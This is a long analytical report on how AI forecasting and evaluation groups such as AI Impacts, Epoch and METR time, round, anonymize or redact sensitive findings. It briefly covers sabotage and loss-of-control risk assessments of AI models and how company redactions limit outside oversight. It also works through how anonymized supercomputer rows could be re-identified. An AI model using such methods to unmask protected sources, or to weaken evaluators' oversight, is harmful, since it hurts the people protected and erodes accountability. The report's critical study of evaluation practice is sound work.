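The AI Futures Project circulated its drafts mostly in private. According to the scenario's website, more than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027* before its release in April 2025, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The authors also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves. Authors can learn from an exercise that, for instance, a government would probably step in earlier than they had assumed. They learn much less about when AI will reach a given level, because the organizers usually have to assume that timing in advance.

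The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next. They scrapped many completed drafts and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that branches from the same story. Scott Alexander, a blogger and one of the five authors, rewrote the material to make it more engaging.

These steps took time and seem to have been meant to improve quality. The delay had a drawback, since Daniel Kokotajlo's own median estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario came out.

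The authors published the scenario with five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how fast AI would improve after automating its own research), the goals AI systems might have, and security. Critics could therefore examine its assumptions, and they soon found problems that the early readers had missed or failed to get fixed.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long analysis of the timelines supplement. One target was a version of the model in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *N* doublings take

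*T* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*N*−1)) = 10*T* × (1 − 0.9^*N*)

The total never exceeds 10*T*, however large *N* gets. If *T* is 5 months, ten doublings take about 33 months, twenty take 44, and thirty take 48. The last ten doublings make the time horizon about a thousand times longer but add only four months. After 50 months the horizon is infinite. So the forecast depends heavily on the assumed 10%, and little on how capable today's models are or how capable a future model has to be. Titotal also found places where the code didn't match the written description.

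Eli Lifland, a co-author, replied publicly. He accepted some of the criticisms, disputed how much they affected the overall forecast, and changed the supplement. The project had also offered to pay readers who found errors. That December it published a new timelines model, which gave later dates than the original.

This is a better record of correction than Cotra's draft has, partly because the authors had released a finished work and had to defend it. It also suggests a limit of private review. A hundred readers of a long scenario are likely to notice an implausible plot, but few will run the code. The AI Futures Project doesn't seem to have published its reviewers' comments, as Open Philanthropy did for Carlsmith, so outsiders can't tell whether an early reader raised the problem with the curve. They know only how many people gave feedback, and the authors chose most of those people.

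### The timing of AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Each time it has asked when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the combined estimate from all four rounds and shows that it has moved much closer. The public's wait for the results has varied even more than the estimate.

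| Survey | Respondents | First results | Approximate lag | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | May 2017 | A year | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | August 4, 2022 | One day | 2059 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | January 5, 2024 | Ten weeks | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | September 2026 | 21 months | 2042 |

The 2022 results came out the quickest: Grace (2022) posted them as preliminary the day after the survey closed and promised more detail later. For the next round, the team released the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) in January and a revised version at the end of April.

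The fourth round of the survey seemed close to publication for more than a year. AlexChalk (2025) asked forum users for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024*, and Grace replied on July 30, 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. On October 31 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were "coming soon!" In April 2026, the FAQ was still the newest post on the blog. Press reports date the release to September 2026, although the headline may have appeared on the AI Impacts website a few weeks earlier.

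AI Impacts does not appear to have given a reason for the delay. Safety concerns are an unlikely reason, because the team had previously released similar findings within weeks, including the median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and Grace kept telling people that the new results were coming.

Concern for quality probably explains part of the delay. AI Impacts published the FAQ so that misunderstandings about earlier rounds wouldn't confuse readers of the 2024 results, and it conceded that its 2022 blog post had been terse. The fast release in 2022 may therefore have created some of the confusion it was still clearing up three years later. AI Impacts also reanalyzed the 2023 survey and released the code.

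The team also had to clean the new data. According to Portfolio, it wrote to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 responses. It then removed the 23% that came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. In the FAQ, Grace had listed the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed responses among the weaknesses of a rival survey. The two surveys may have excluded responses for quite different reasons, but a team that expected this comparison would want to document its own exclusions carefully.

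None of this obviously takes 21 months. AI Impacts is a small project, so the delay was most likely due to a shortage of staff time, though this is an inference. At least one mistake remained despite the delay. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page lists 2,778 respondents for the year before.

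### What a late forecast is worth

How much a delay matters depends first on how far ahead the forecast looks. When researchers answered in December 2024, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was about 18 years away, and the 21 months before publication used up about a tenth of that period. For a milestone expected in four years, the same delay would use up 44%, and readers might have little time left to prepare. The surveys include many questions about milestones this close. In the 2023 round, researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of managing several specific tasks by 2028, such as building a payment processing site from scratch.

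The researchers may also have changed their minds in the meantime. The median date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 12 years in the roughly fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period AI Impacts called eventful, and by another five years in the fourteen months after that. At the most recent pace, it would have shifted by about seven and a half years, to 2034 or 2035, over the 21 months that the 2024 results were waiting. At the 2016–2022 pace it would have shifted by about seven months, and at the 2022–2023 pace by 18 years, to 2024, which had already passed. These extrapolations show how little a reader in September 2026 could infer about current opinion from the 2024 median, and are not forecasts of what researchers would say now.

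The number may have a larger problem than being out of date. When the team asked when every occupation would be automatable, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence, and the team couldn't fully explain the gap. For a reader who wants to know when advanced AI will arrive, that gap is a bigger concern than the delay. The delay matters more to someone tracking whether, and how fast, researchers are still revising their dates.

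The delay also affected an ongoing political debate. Portfolio reported the results as evidence of wider support for the warnings AI company insiders were giving at the time, though it noted that the data were more than 18 months old. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, used the survey as a broader sample alongside interviews with twelve current and former employees. It also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower AI development on September 12.

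One survey question asked researchers what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of those who responded, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one, meaning the pace of late 2024. They answered 21 months before Amodei made his proposal, so the results don't show what the profession thinks of it.

The delay doesn't harm other uses of the survey. AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, so the 2024 round can be compared with other rounds just as well as if it had been published promptly. Late publication even slightly helps anyone scoring the forecasts, because some of the short-term ones can be checked right away.

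AI Impacts could have kept these benefits without making everyone wait by releasing a few preliminary medians in early 2025 and the full analysis later, as it had done in 2022. Like Cotra, it would have risked people quoting the preliminary figures for years, and removing almost a quarter of the respondents might have changed those figures. But the median had moved by five years since the previous round, so a small correction would probably have harmed readers less than going 21 months without the number.

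## Rounding, grouping and anonymizing sensitive figures

An organization can coarsen a result instead of withholding it, which means publishing it in a less exact form. Staff can round a number, merge it into a group, or remove the name attached to it. Epoch's data on Chinese supercomputers is the clearest example from the five organizations.

### Epoch's Chinese supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is based on public information about roughly 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and 2025. Three of the four authors were affiliated with Epoch, which hosts the dataset. A system qualified if it contained chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The leading systems' performance grew 2.5 times a year. The United States had about 75% of the total performance in the dataset,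 and China had about 15%.

Epoch AI publishes everything it has on systems outside China and Hong Kong. For Chinese systems, staff conceal the names, round every numerical field to one significant figure (Epoch AI, *GPU Clusters Documentation*, 2025), and remove the links to sources (Epoch AI, *GPU clusters*). Pilz and colleagues' paper omits their method for finding Chinese systems.

The stated purpose is to protect public sources, not to withhold knowledge about Chinese computing that might be dangerous. Epoch AI was responding to reports that China had become less open because American think tanks were writing about it more, and it wanted to reduce the risk that website owners would remove information. Pilz and colleagues called their own redaction a precaution, since Chinese websites cited in public reports had previously been censored or replaced with malware.

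Chinese owners have reasons to avoid attention. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, the US government often responded to announcements of Chinese supercomputers with sanctions, and in 2022 China stopped submitting systems to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. Some owners may also be using smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues feared that this secrecy would reduce their dataset's coverage, but found that it had done little damage so far. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, then more again for 2024, and throughout that period the dataset covered between 10% and 20% of China's computing performance, as estimated by the market research firm IDC.

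Epoch may give "trusted researchers" the full data on request, but it doesn't explain who qualifies. This matters because other readers have no links for checking the Chinese entries. An American official could arguably qualify, but is also the person whose attention an owner would most want to avoid.

### What one significant figure hides

Rounding to one significant figure leaves only one nonzero digit, so 23,400 chips become 20,000. How much this hides depends on that digit.

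| Published figure | True value lies between | True value relative to published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 and 1.5 | 5% lower to 50% higher |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2.5 | 25% lower to 25% higher |
| 3 | 2.5 and 3.5 | 17% lower to 17% higher |
| 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 10% lower to 10% higher |
| 9 | 8.5 and 9.5 | 6% lower to 6% higher |

An owner whose system appears as a 9 gets much less protection than one whose system appears as a 1 or a 2. Epoch could protect owners more evenly by grouping systems into bands that each cover the same ratio, such as 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2.25.

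Rounding can hide large changes at a single site and exaggerate small ones. If a cluster grew from 15,500 chips to 24,500, an increase of 58%, the public file would show 20,000 both times. If another grew from 14,900 to 15,100, it would appear to have doubled from 10,000 to 20,000.

The growth rate is much sturdier. At 2.5 times a year, performance multiplies by 2.5⁶, or about 244, over six years. Suppose a reader estimated that growth from just two systems, one at the start and one at the end, and had the worst possible luck with rounding. The first system's true value is 1.5 and the file shows 2, which overstates it by a third. The last system's true value is just under 1.5 and the file shows 1, which understates it by a third. Together these errors halve the apparent growth. If they went the other way, they would double it. The annual rate would then come out between

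(244 ÷ 2)^(1/6) ≈ 2.2 and (244 × 2)^(1/6) ≈ 2.8

Pilz and colleagues used 57 systems, each of which ranked in the world's top ten when it started up. With that many systems, most of the rounding errors cancel out. If Epoch had rounded all 57, and they were spread evenly over the six years, the rounding would typically shift the growth rate by only about 1%, to around 2.48 or 2.53. The paper's 90% confidence interval is wider, from 2.4 to 2.7. Epoch rounds only the Chinese systems, though, and Pilz and colleagues presumably worked from the exact figures.

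This works because six years of growth is much larger than the rounding error. Over a single year, the same rounding errors could make 2.5-fold growth look like anything from 1.25-fold to 5-fold. Rounding can also distort a total when one system dominates it. If China's largest system had a true value of 1.49 and appeared as 1, the national total would omit a third of that system's performance.

### Re-identifying a system

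Someone trying to identify a Chinese system can combine the rounded figures in its row to narrow down its size if the row still shows the chip type. Epoch mentions removing names and links but not chip types. For example, an invented row might list 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a performance of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The rounded chip count alone allows anything from 9,500 to 15,000 chips. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 8-bit precision common in AI training, so the performance figure implies between about 12,600 and 17,700 chips. Together, the two figures narrow the range to between about 12,600 and 15,000 chips, which is less than half as wide as the range from the chip count alone.

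Power and cost figures can further narrow the range of possible chip counts. Pilz and colleagues estimated power for 85% of systems, mostly by multiplying the chip count by factors printed in the paper, and they calculated cost in a similar way when owners hadn't reported it. Calculated this way, both figures are rounded multiples of the hidden chip count. A reader who has narrowed the count can search the news for a company that announced a cluster of that size in the right year.

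The paper itself makes the owners of some anonymized entries easier to identify. It was meant to avoid identifying details throughout, but also to show how complete its data was, so it compares the data with public claims about particular companies. It lists about 8,000 chips for ByteDance. Its footnotes mention two Tencent systems of unknown performance and 30,000 Nvidia H20 chips that DeepSeek probably owns. The H20s were excluded because they might not all be in one place. Anyone who saw an anonymous entry for 30,000 H20s could make a good guess at the owner.

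They also give China's yearly totals to three significant figures. The total rose from 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2022 to 4.18 × 10¹⁹ in 2023, an increase of 7.2 × 10¹⁸. If a single new system accounted for the whole increase, its row would show 7 × 10¹⁸, but a reader could get the second digit by subtraction. More than one system probably contributed, but the totals still rule out some combinations. Epoch could prevent this by rounding the totals as well.

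A cluster's owner knows its size and may recognize it however Epoch rounds the figures, but these precautions may still protect the sources because the owner can't easily tell which web page revealed the cluster. Removing the links and the search method therefore probably does the most to protect the sources. Rounding helps mainly by making it harder for a think tank to publish an exact figure about a named Chinese company and cite Epoch for it.

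### Why Epoch names data centers

By contrast, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) named 13 large American data centers and gave estimates of their power, computing capacity and cost, along with satellite pictures of the construction. Epoch wanted the public, researchers, policymakers and investors to understand an expansion whose details had been unclear. By September 2026, the project covered 86 sites, which had 44% of the world's AI computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

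That month Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. By November, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle first, at about 1,037 megawatts, and still listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts.

Epoch estimates that about 80% of these figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so they are less exact than they look. For Colossus 2, that means a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Rounding its figure to one significant digit would give 900, which covers 850 to 950, so rounding would hide far less than the existing uncertainty does. The top two sites differ by only about 10%, so their order is uncertain too. If any part of such an entry is sensitive, it is the name and location.

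Epoch now names Chinese sites as well as American ones, so the difference can't be fully explained by a policy of coarsening Chinese data and publishing American data in full, although the two databases roughly followed that pattern in 2025. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) gives the site's county and province, identifies Alibaba as the owner of the chips, and estimates the power at 169 megawatts. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 221 megawatts and suggests that ByteDance owns the chips, which Epoch marks as speculative. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a third site at 170 megawatts.

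Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization based on Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the small number to the limits of what people can verify from open sources. A fourth, Huawei Wuhu, appears in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* for November.

A better explanation is that the new evidence, such as satellite photographs taken by others, is harder for a company to remove than its own web pages. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff recognize AI data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and substations. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that how much power its computers use. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. In the United States, staff can also get permits from local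 governments, which a company can't withdraw in response to Epoch's use of them.

On this principle, Epoch would coarsen data whenever it might lose the source by publishing it, regardless of country. However, Epoch doesn't appear to have stated such a principle or compared its two rules in public. The Epoch AI announcement of the hub comes closest. It contrasts the older database's reliance on company disclosures and media reports with the independent checks that images and permits allow. Epoch presents these checks as a way to get more detailed and reliable data, not as a reason for naming sites.

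The explanation also doesn't fully fit the Chinese sites. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reported that Epoch had estimated Horinger's capacity from what it could see from above instead of official data, and had checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators. But Epoch AI also lists company disclosures among its evidence for Horinger, and its account of Ulanqab draws on VNET's announcements. Owners could take down those disclosures and announcements. In November, Epoch published a report on what Horinger shows about China's "compute gap", which estimated Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2. Epoch had earlier linked this kind of American attention to declining Chinese openness.

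Owners might also redesign their data centers to reveal less from the outside, though this would cost much more than deleting a press release. Epoch AI acknowledges that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external cooling fans, but it expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Physical security would be another reason to hide names, since a map of major sites that marks their substations and generators might help a saboteur. Anyone can get most of this information by buying the images and reading the permits, so Epoch adds little that a well-funded attacker couldn't find, though it saves a less capable one a good deal of work. Epoch doesn't seem to have discussed this concern publicly, and it would apply at least as strongly to American sites, which Epoch names freely.

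Naming sites also lets readers follow corrections. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Horinger from 184 to 170 megawatts. If Epoch had rounded to one significant figure, both estimates would have been 200 megawatts, and nobody outside the organization could have seen the change.

The older database is now deprecated, but its anonymized Chinese entries remain available. Epoch used it to find sites for the newer database, so some sites probably appear in both. If an anonymized site is among them, its named page in the newer database could help a reader identify the anonymous row.

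### Test tasks, survey answers and invented companies

METR keeps many of its time-horizon tasks private for the same reason that Epoch withholds most FrontierMath problems. *How to game the METR plot* objected that METR has published the topics of its tasks, which may be enough for a company to game the result. A company that knows what the longer tasks involve can train its models on similar ones, perhaps without intending to raise its score.

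Writing for METR, a main contributor to the time horizon paper gives some support to this worry. The original suite had only about 170 tasks, and too few of them were over two hours long to evaluate newer models well. The contributor also points out that developers can train models on anything a computer can grade automatically, and already do so extensively. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. When the evidence is this thin, training on a few kinds of long task could noticeably raise the estimate.

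Keeping the tasks private stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar tasks. The higher score reflects the model's ability if this training improves its software work in general, but overstates it if the model improves only on problems like METR's. Outsiders can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

METR could hide the topics too, but readers need to know what kind of work a time horizon covers to interpret it. The same method has produced time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer visually. Adding new tasks is a better remedy, and the author expected METR to expand the suite.

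AI Impacts has released survey responses without the respondents' identities. Readers lose very little, because the median forecast is the same without the names. Withholding a Chinese supercomputer's name and link matters more, because readers would use them to check that the system exists.

Removing names may not be enough to anonymize respondents. AI Impacts recruits researchers who have published papers, so the pool of possible respondents is largely public. Suppose a file sorted the 2,778 people who answered in 2023 by 20 countries, five career stages and ten research fields. That makes 1,000 combinations, with fewer than three people in each on average, and a colleague could probably identify some of them. If the file used four regions, five career stages and three broad fields, there would be 60 combinations, with about 46 people in each on average. Some groups would still be tiny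 because researchers aren't spread evenly across them. The broader fields would also prevent other analysts from checking whether, say, robotics researchers gave later dates than everyone else.

*AI 2027* calls its leading American developer OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, both invented names. The stated reason was to avoid singling out a real company. The names didn't protect a confidential fact, since nobody knew which company would be ahead in 2027. Using a real name would have meant predicting the leader with little basis and accusing identifiable people of reckless decisions they hadn't made. Many readers will think of OpenAI and DeepSeek anyway.

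AI 2027 names the United States and China, so readers can follow the politics. They can also compare its dates and computing figures with what happens. But it uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to represent whichever AI company is leading, so it can't be wrong about which company that is.

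## What AI companies may remove from METR's evaluations

Epoch decides for itself how precisely to describe a data center, but METR learns many of its most important facts from AI companies and needs their agreement to publish them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without asking the developer.

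A company with an approval right can stop METR from publishing a report. If it has only a right to redact, it can remove particular facts, but METR publishes the rest. A company can also withhold information from METR. Between 2023 and 2026, companies gave up approval rights over METR's largest risk reports but kept the power to redact and to limit access.

| Date | METR's work | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
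| 2023 | Tests of GPT-4 and Claude | METR had no right to disclose what it learned |
| August 2025 | Report on GPT-5 | OpenAI reviewed the report before publication |
| October 2025 | Review of an Anthropic risk report | METR saw the unredacted text and commented on Anthropic's redactions |
| May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report on four companies | Companies could redact nonpublic facts or leave silently, but couldn't block the report |
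| October 2026 | METR staff placed inside Anthropic | Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions |
| November 2026 | Report on the pace of AI research at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but not METR's overall conclusions |

### Nondisclosure agreements and company review

In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, which gave it no right to disclose what it learned. It published few details, even in the longer account it released that August.

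*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots of testing before release, not the audits some people took them for. The companies had given METR some nonpublic access and free computing credits, but had made no formal commitment to provide access. METR particularly wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversaw the companies and would tell people if anything really concerning was happening. People therefore could not conclude from METR's silence at that stage that a model was safe.

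By August 2025 METR was publishing long reports on individual models, but it had to submit some of them to the model's developer for review and approval. The GPT-5 report went through such a review and included a "Note on independence". METR's Lucas Sato later listed the redactions in a forum comment: details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publication. He wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for a company to review a report like this one, which METR did not intend as robust, formal oversight.

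Readers have to take his word about the conclusions, but the list helps them judge what they are missing. The missing extracts from the model's reasoning matter little if the published ones are typical, but the wording of the checklist could matter more. If the checklist recorded facts that OpenAI had vouched for, as its name suggests, the strength of METR's conclusions depends on exactly what OpenAI said. "We did not train the model to do X" is a stronger assurance than "we are not aware of having trained the model to do X", and a summary can easily omit the difference.

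### Reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

In October 2025 METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own models. Its first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see which passages the public would not.

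METR obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation, and the two organizations revised their documents several times as a result. METR (2025) found that the redactions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly, and that the public version accurately showed where the redactions were.

METR's assessment of the removals helps readers who can't see the missing text, but METR could only judge removals it knew about. For many claims, it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

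METR (2026) did the same in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It reviewed two versions of the report, dated February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews. Each has an appendix on how they differed, so readers can see whether the later version changed METR's conclusions.

METR was much more critical that May, when it reviewed the section of another Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, which relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. So METR can publish a clearly unfavorable review of a company that gives it access.

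The same review also shows that METR's checks on redactions can miss evidence a company leaves out. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic hadn't asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the staff survey, whose results it had only summarized. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

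A company can publish a report with no redactions and still withhold most of the evidence a reader would need to check it. Comparing the redacted and unredacted drafts won't reveal this, because the evidence was never in either of them. A reviewer has to work out what a skeptical reader would want to see, then look for it in the company's own records.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other nonpublic data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This helps readers more than a finding that the redactions were reasonable, because it shows which way the missing information would change their view. Even if each redaction were justified, together they could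 still leave a misleading impression.

### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's largest exercise with several companies was a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published that May, describes the terms in unusual detail. The process went roughly as follows:

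1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also supplied nonpublic information about what the models could do, how its staff used them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its nonpublic facts METR could disclose. It could have a fact removed, or have METR print it without the company's name. Until a company approved the use of any such information, it could leave the pilot and METR would not announce it.
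4. METR wrote a single public report on the industry as a whole.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a courtesy draft. METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to comments, but it did not ask for approval.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. A company with that right could refuse permission until METR softened any conclusion the company disliked. The pilot's terms let a company remove a fact supporting a conclusion, but METR could still publish the conclusion. The companies also received the courtesy draft late in the process, when they had presumably already approved their information and given up the option of leaving silently.

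The right to redact still gave the companies a good deal of influence. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR decided what counted as important, and described this as a subjective judgment. It also acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it hadn't marked these removals because the conclusions didn't depend on them. The statement therefore means only that METR thought it could reach the same conclusions without the missing material, though readers might take it to mean that the companies removed almost nothing.

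METR also disclosed that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities. In some cases, it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

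A careful editor would cut a weak and irrelevant claim whether or not it was flattering, but METR described this policy only for unflattering claims. If it kept equally weak claims that made a company look good, the report would lean slightly in the companies' favor, even though every cut was defensible. METR could settle the question by saying whether it held flattering claims to the same standard.

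The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a bigger loss for readers. A policymaker who learns that AI agents pose some risk at "frontier companies" can't tell which company most needs to improve, and a careful company gets little credit. But four competitors might never have agreed to take part in a public ranking, and METR gave up the comparisons in return for access to all of them at once.

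METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, rates the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk. But METR cautioned in a footnote to the Frontier Risk Report that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR also thinks future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

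### How silent exit distorts the results

Letting companies leave silently can bias published results even if everything METR publishes is accurate. Suppose 100 companies take part in an assessment and 20 have bad findings. If half of those 20 leave before publication and everyone else stays, the published results cover 90 companies, 10 of which have bad findings. The share with bad findings drops from 20% to about 11%.

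More generally, if *p* is the true share with bad findings and *q* is the fraction of those companies that leave, then

published share = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

| Fraction of companies with bad findings that leave | Published share if the true share is 20% | Published share if the true share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| A quarter | 16% | 43% |
| Half | 11% | 33% |
| Three-quarters | 6% | 20% |
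| All | 0% | 0% |

These numbers are invented, and there is no sign that any company left METR's pilot, though there wouldn't be one if a company had. The real group was also much smaller, so a single departure would change the results more. If five companies start and the only one with bad findings leaves, the published share of companies with bad findings falls from one in five to zero.

METR could limit the damage by publishing the number of companies that left. In the first example, readers would see that 10 companies had bad findings and 10 had left, so they could conclude that between 10% and 20% of the original group had bad findings. This works well with a hundred companies, but there are so few leading AI developers that people would quickly guess which one had left, and the exit would no longer be silent. METR could instead announce the participants at the start, though some companies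 might then refuse to join.

Even if no company withdraws, one that objects to a paragraph can hint that it might, and METR must then weigh the paragraph against everything else the company has contributed. METR's high bar for contesting redactions makes sense in that situation. A reader who commented on the report concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was plausible in the spring of 2026, but by October AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. A company that wants to make that argument needs to give a credible evaluator access.

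### METR's confidentiality policy and the Mythos Preview delay

METR's agreements limit what it can publish as an organization, while its confidentiality policy, described in February 2026, limits what individual employees may reveal. The policy has six levels of confidentiality, which METR applies to its access to models, funding, policy work and relationships with AI companies. A prefix on documents and chat channels shows the level, so employees don't have to remember it. For each evaluation of a nonpublic model, METR makes a secret copy of its testing software that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

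Many of the precautions concern ordinary conversation. New employees practice answering sensitive questions in a mock interrogation. They refer to a developer by its model's codename, such as "the playful-panda lab". The policy also includes warnings about thin walls and about meeting names in calendar entries, which may appear on a screen outside the room.

When METR employees comment on AI companies, they may use only public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model scored higher than another's in METR's published tests. The ban on unofficial sweeping claims keeps employees from revealing nonpublic information through their silence. If they could say that no company's model was close to managing a certain task whenever that was true, people could infer that something had changed when they stopped saying it.

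The warning about public prediction markets follows the same logic. Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance of some AI milestone by the end of the year, and a METR researcher who has just tested an unreleased model bets until the price reaches 60%. Without the researcher disclosing anything, anyone who knows who placed the bet can infer that the model did well. The warning applies to small bets too, so it keeps some of the best-informed people out of the public forecasts that outsiders use to follow AI progress.

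Employees have more freedom to comment once METR has published something official. After METR's November report on Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more capable models. She based this on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy. Her claim complies with the rule as long as she relied on the public version of the report.

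The policy can also help explain why some results come out late. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but didn't add it to the public time-horizon chart until May 8.

METR doesn't appear to have explained the gap. One likely reason is confidentiality. Information about nonpublic models is in the most restricted category, and the March testing overlapped with the Frontier Risk Report, in which companies controlled the release of such facts. Another likely reason is that the measurement was difficult. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it may have needed time to decide what it could responsibly say.

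The delay mattered little to anyone following the long-term trend. If time horizons double every four months, the frontier time horizon would grow by 24% to 47% during the delay, so 16 hours in March would become roughly 20 to 24 hours in May. The measurement error is probably larger than that for a model this close to the limit of METR's tasks. The delay would have mattered much more to a government that wanted to prepare for the model before other people could use it, because those weeks might have been most of the warning it could get.

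### The Anthropic assessment of August to October 2026

METR's second major risk exercise of 2026 covered only Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. By then METR also had a public page, "Our approach to working with AI companies", for projects that the public might rely on to understand risks. METR refers readers to that page for its current principles.

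According to the Anthropic report, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material. According to a German translation of METR's statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had to remove.

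This is more informative than the spring pilot, in which METR marked a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. But Anthropic also removed much more. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The companies had a similar right to redact in the spring, but METR reported few important losses then. The difference is probably due to the subject, since evidence about how a company speeds up its research consists largely of trade secrets.

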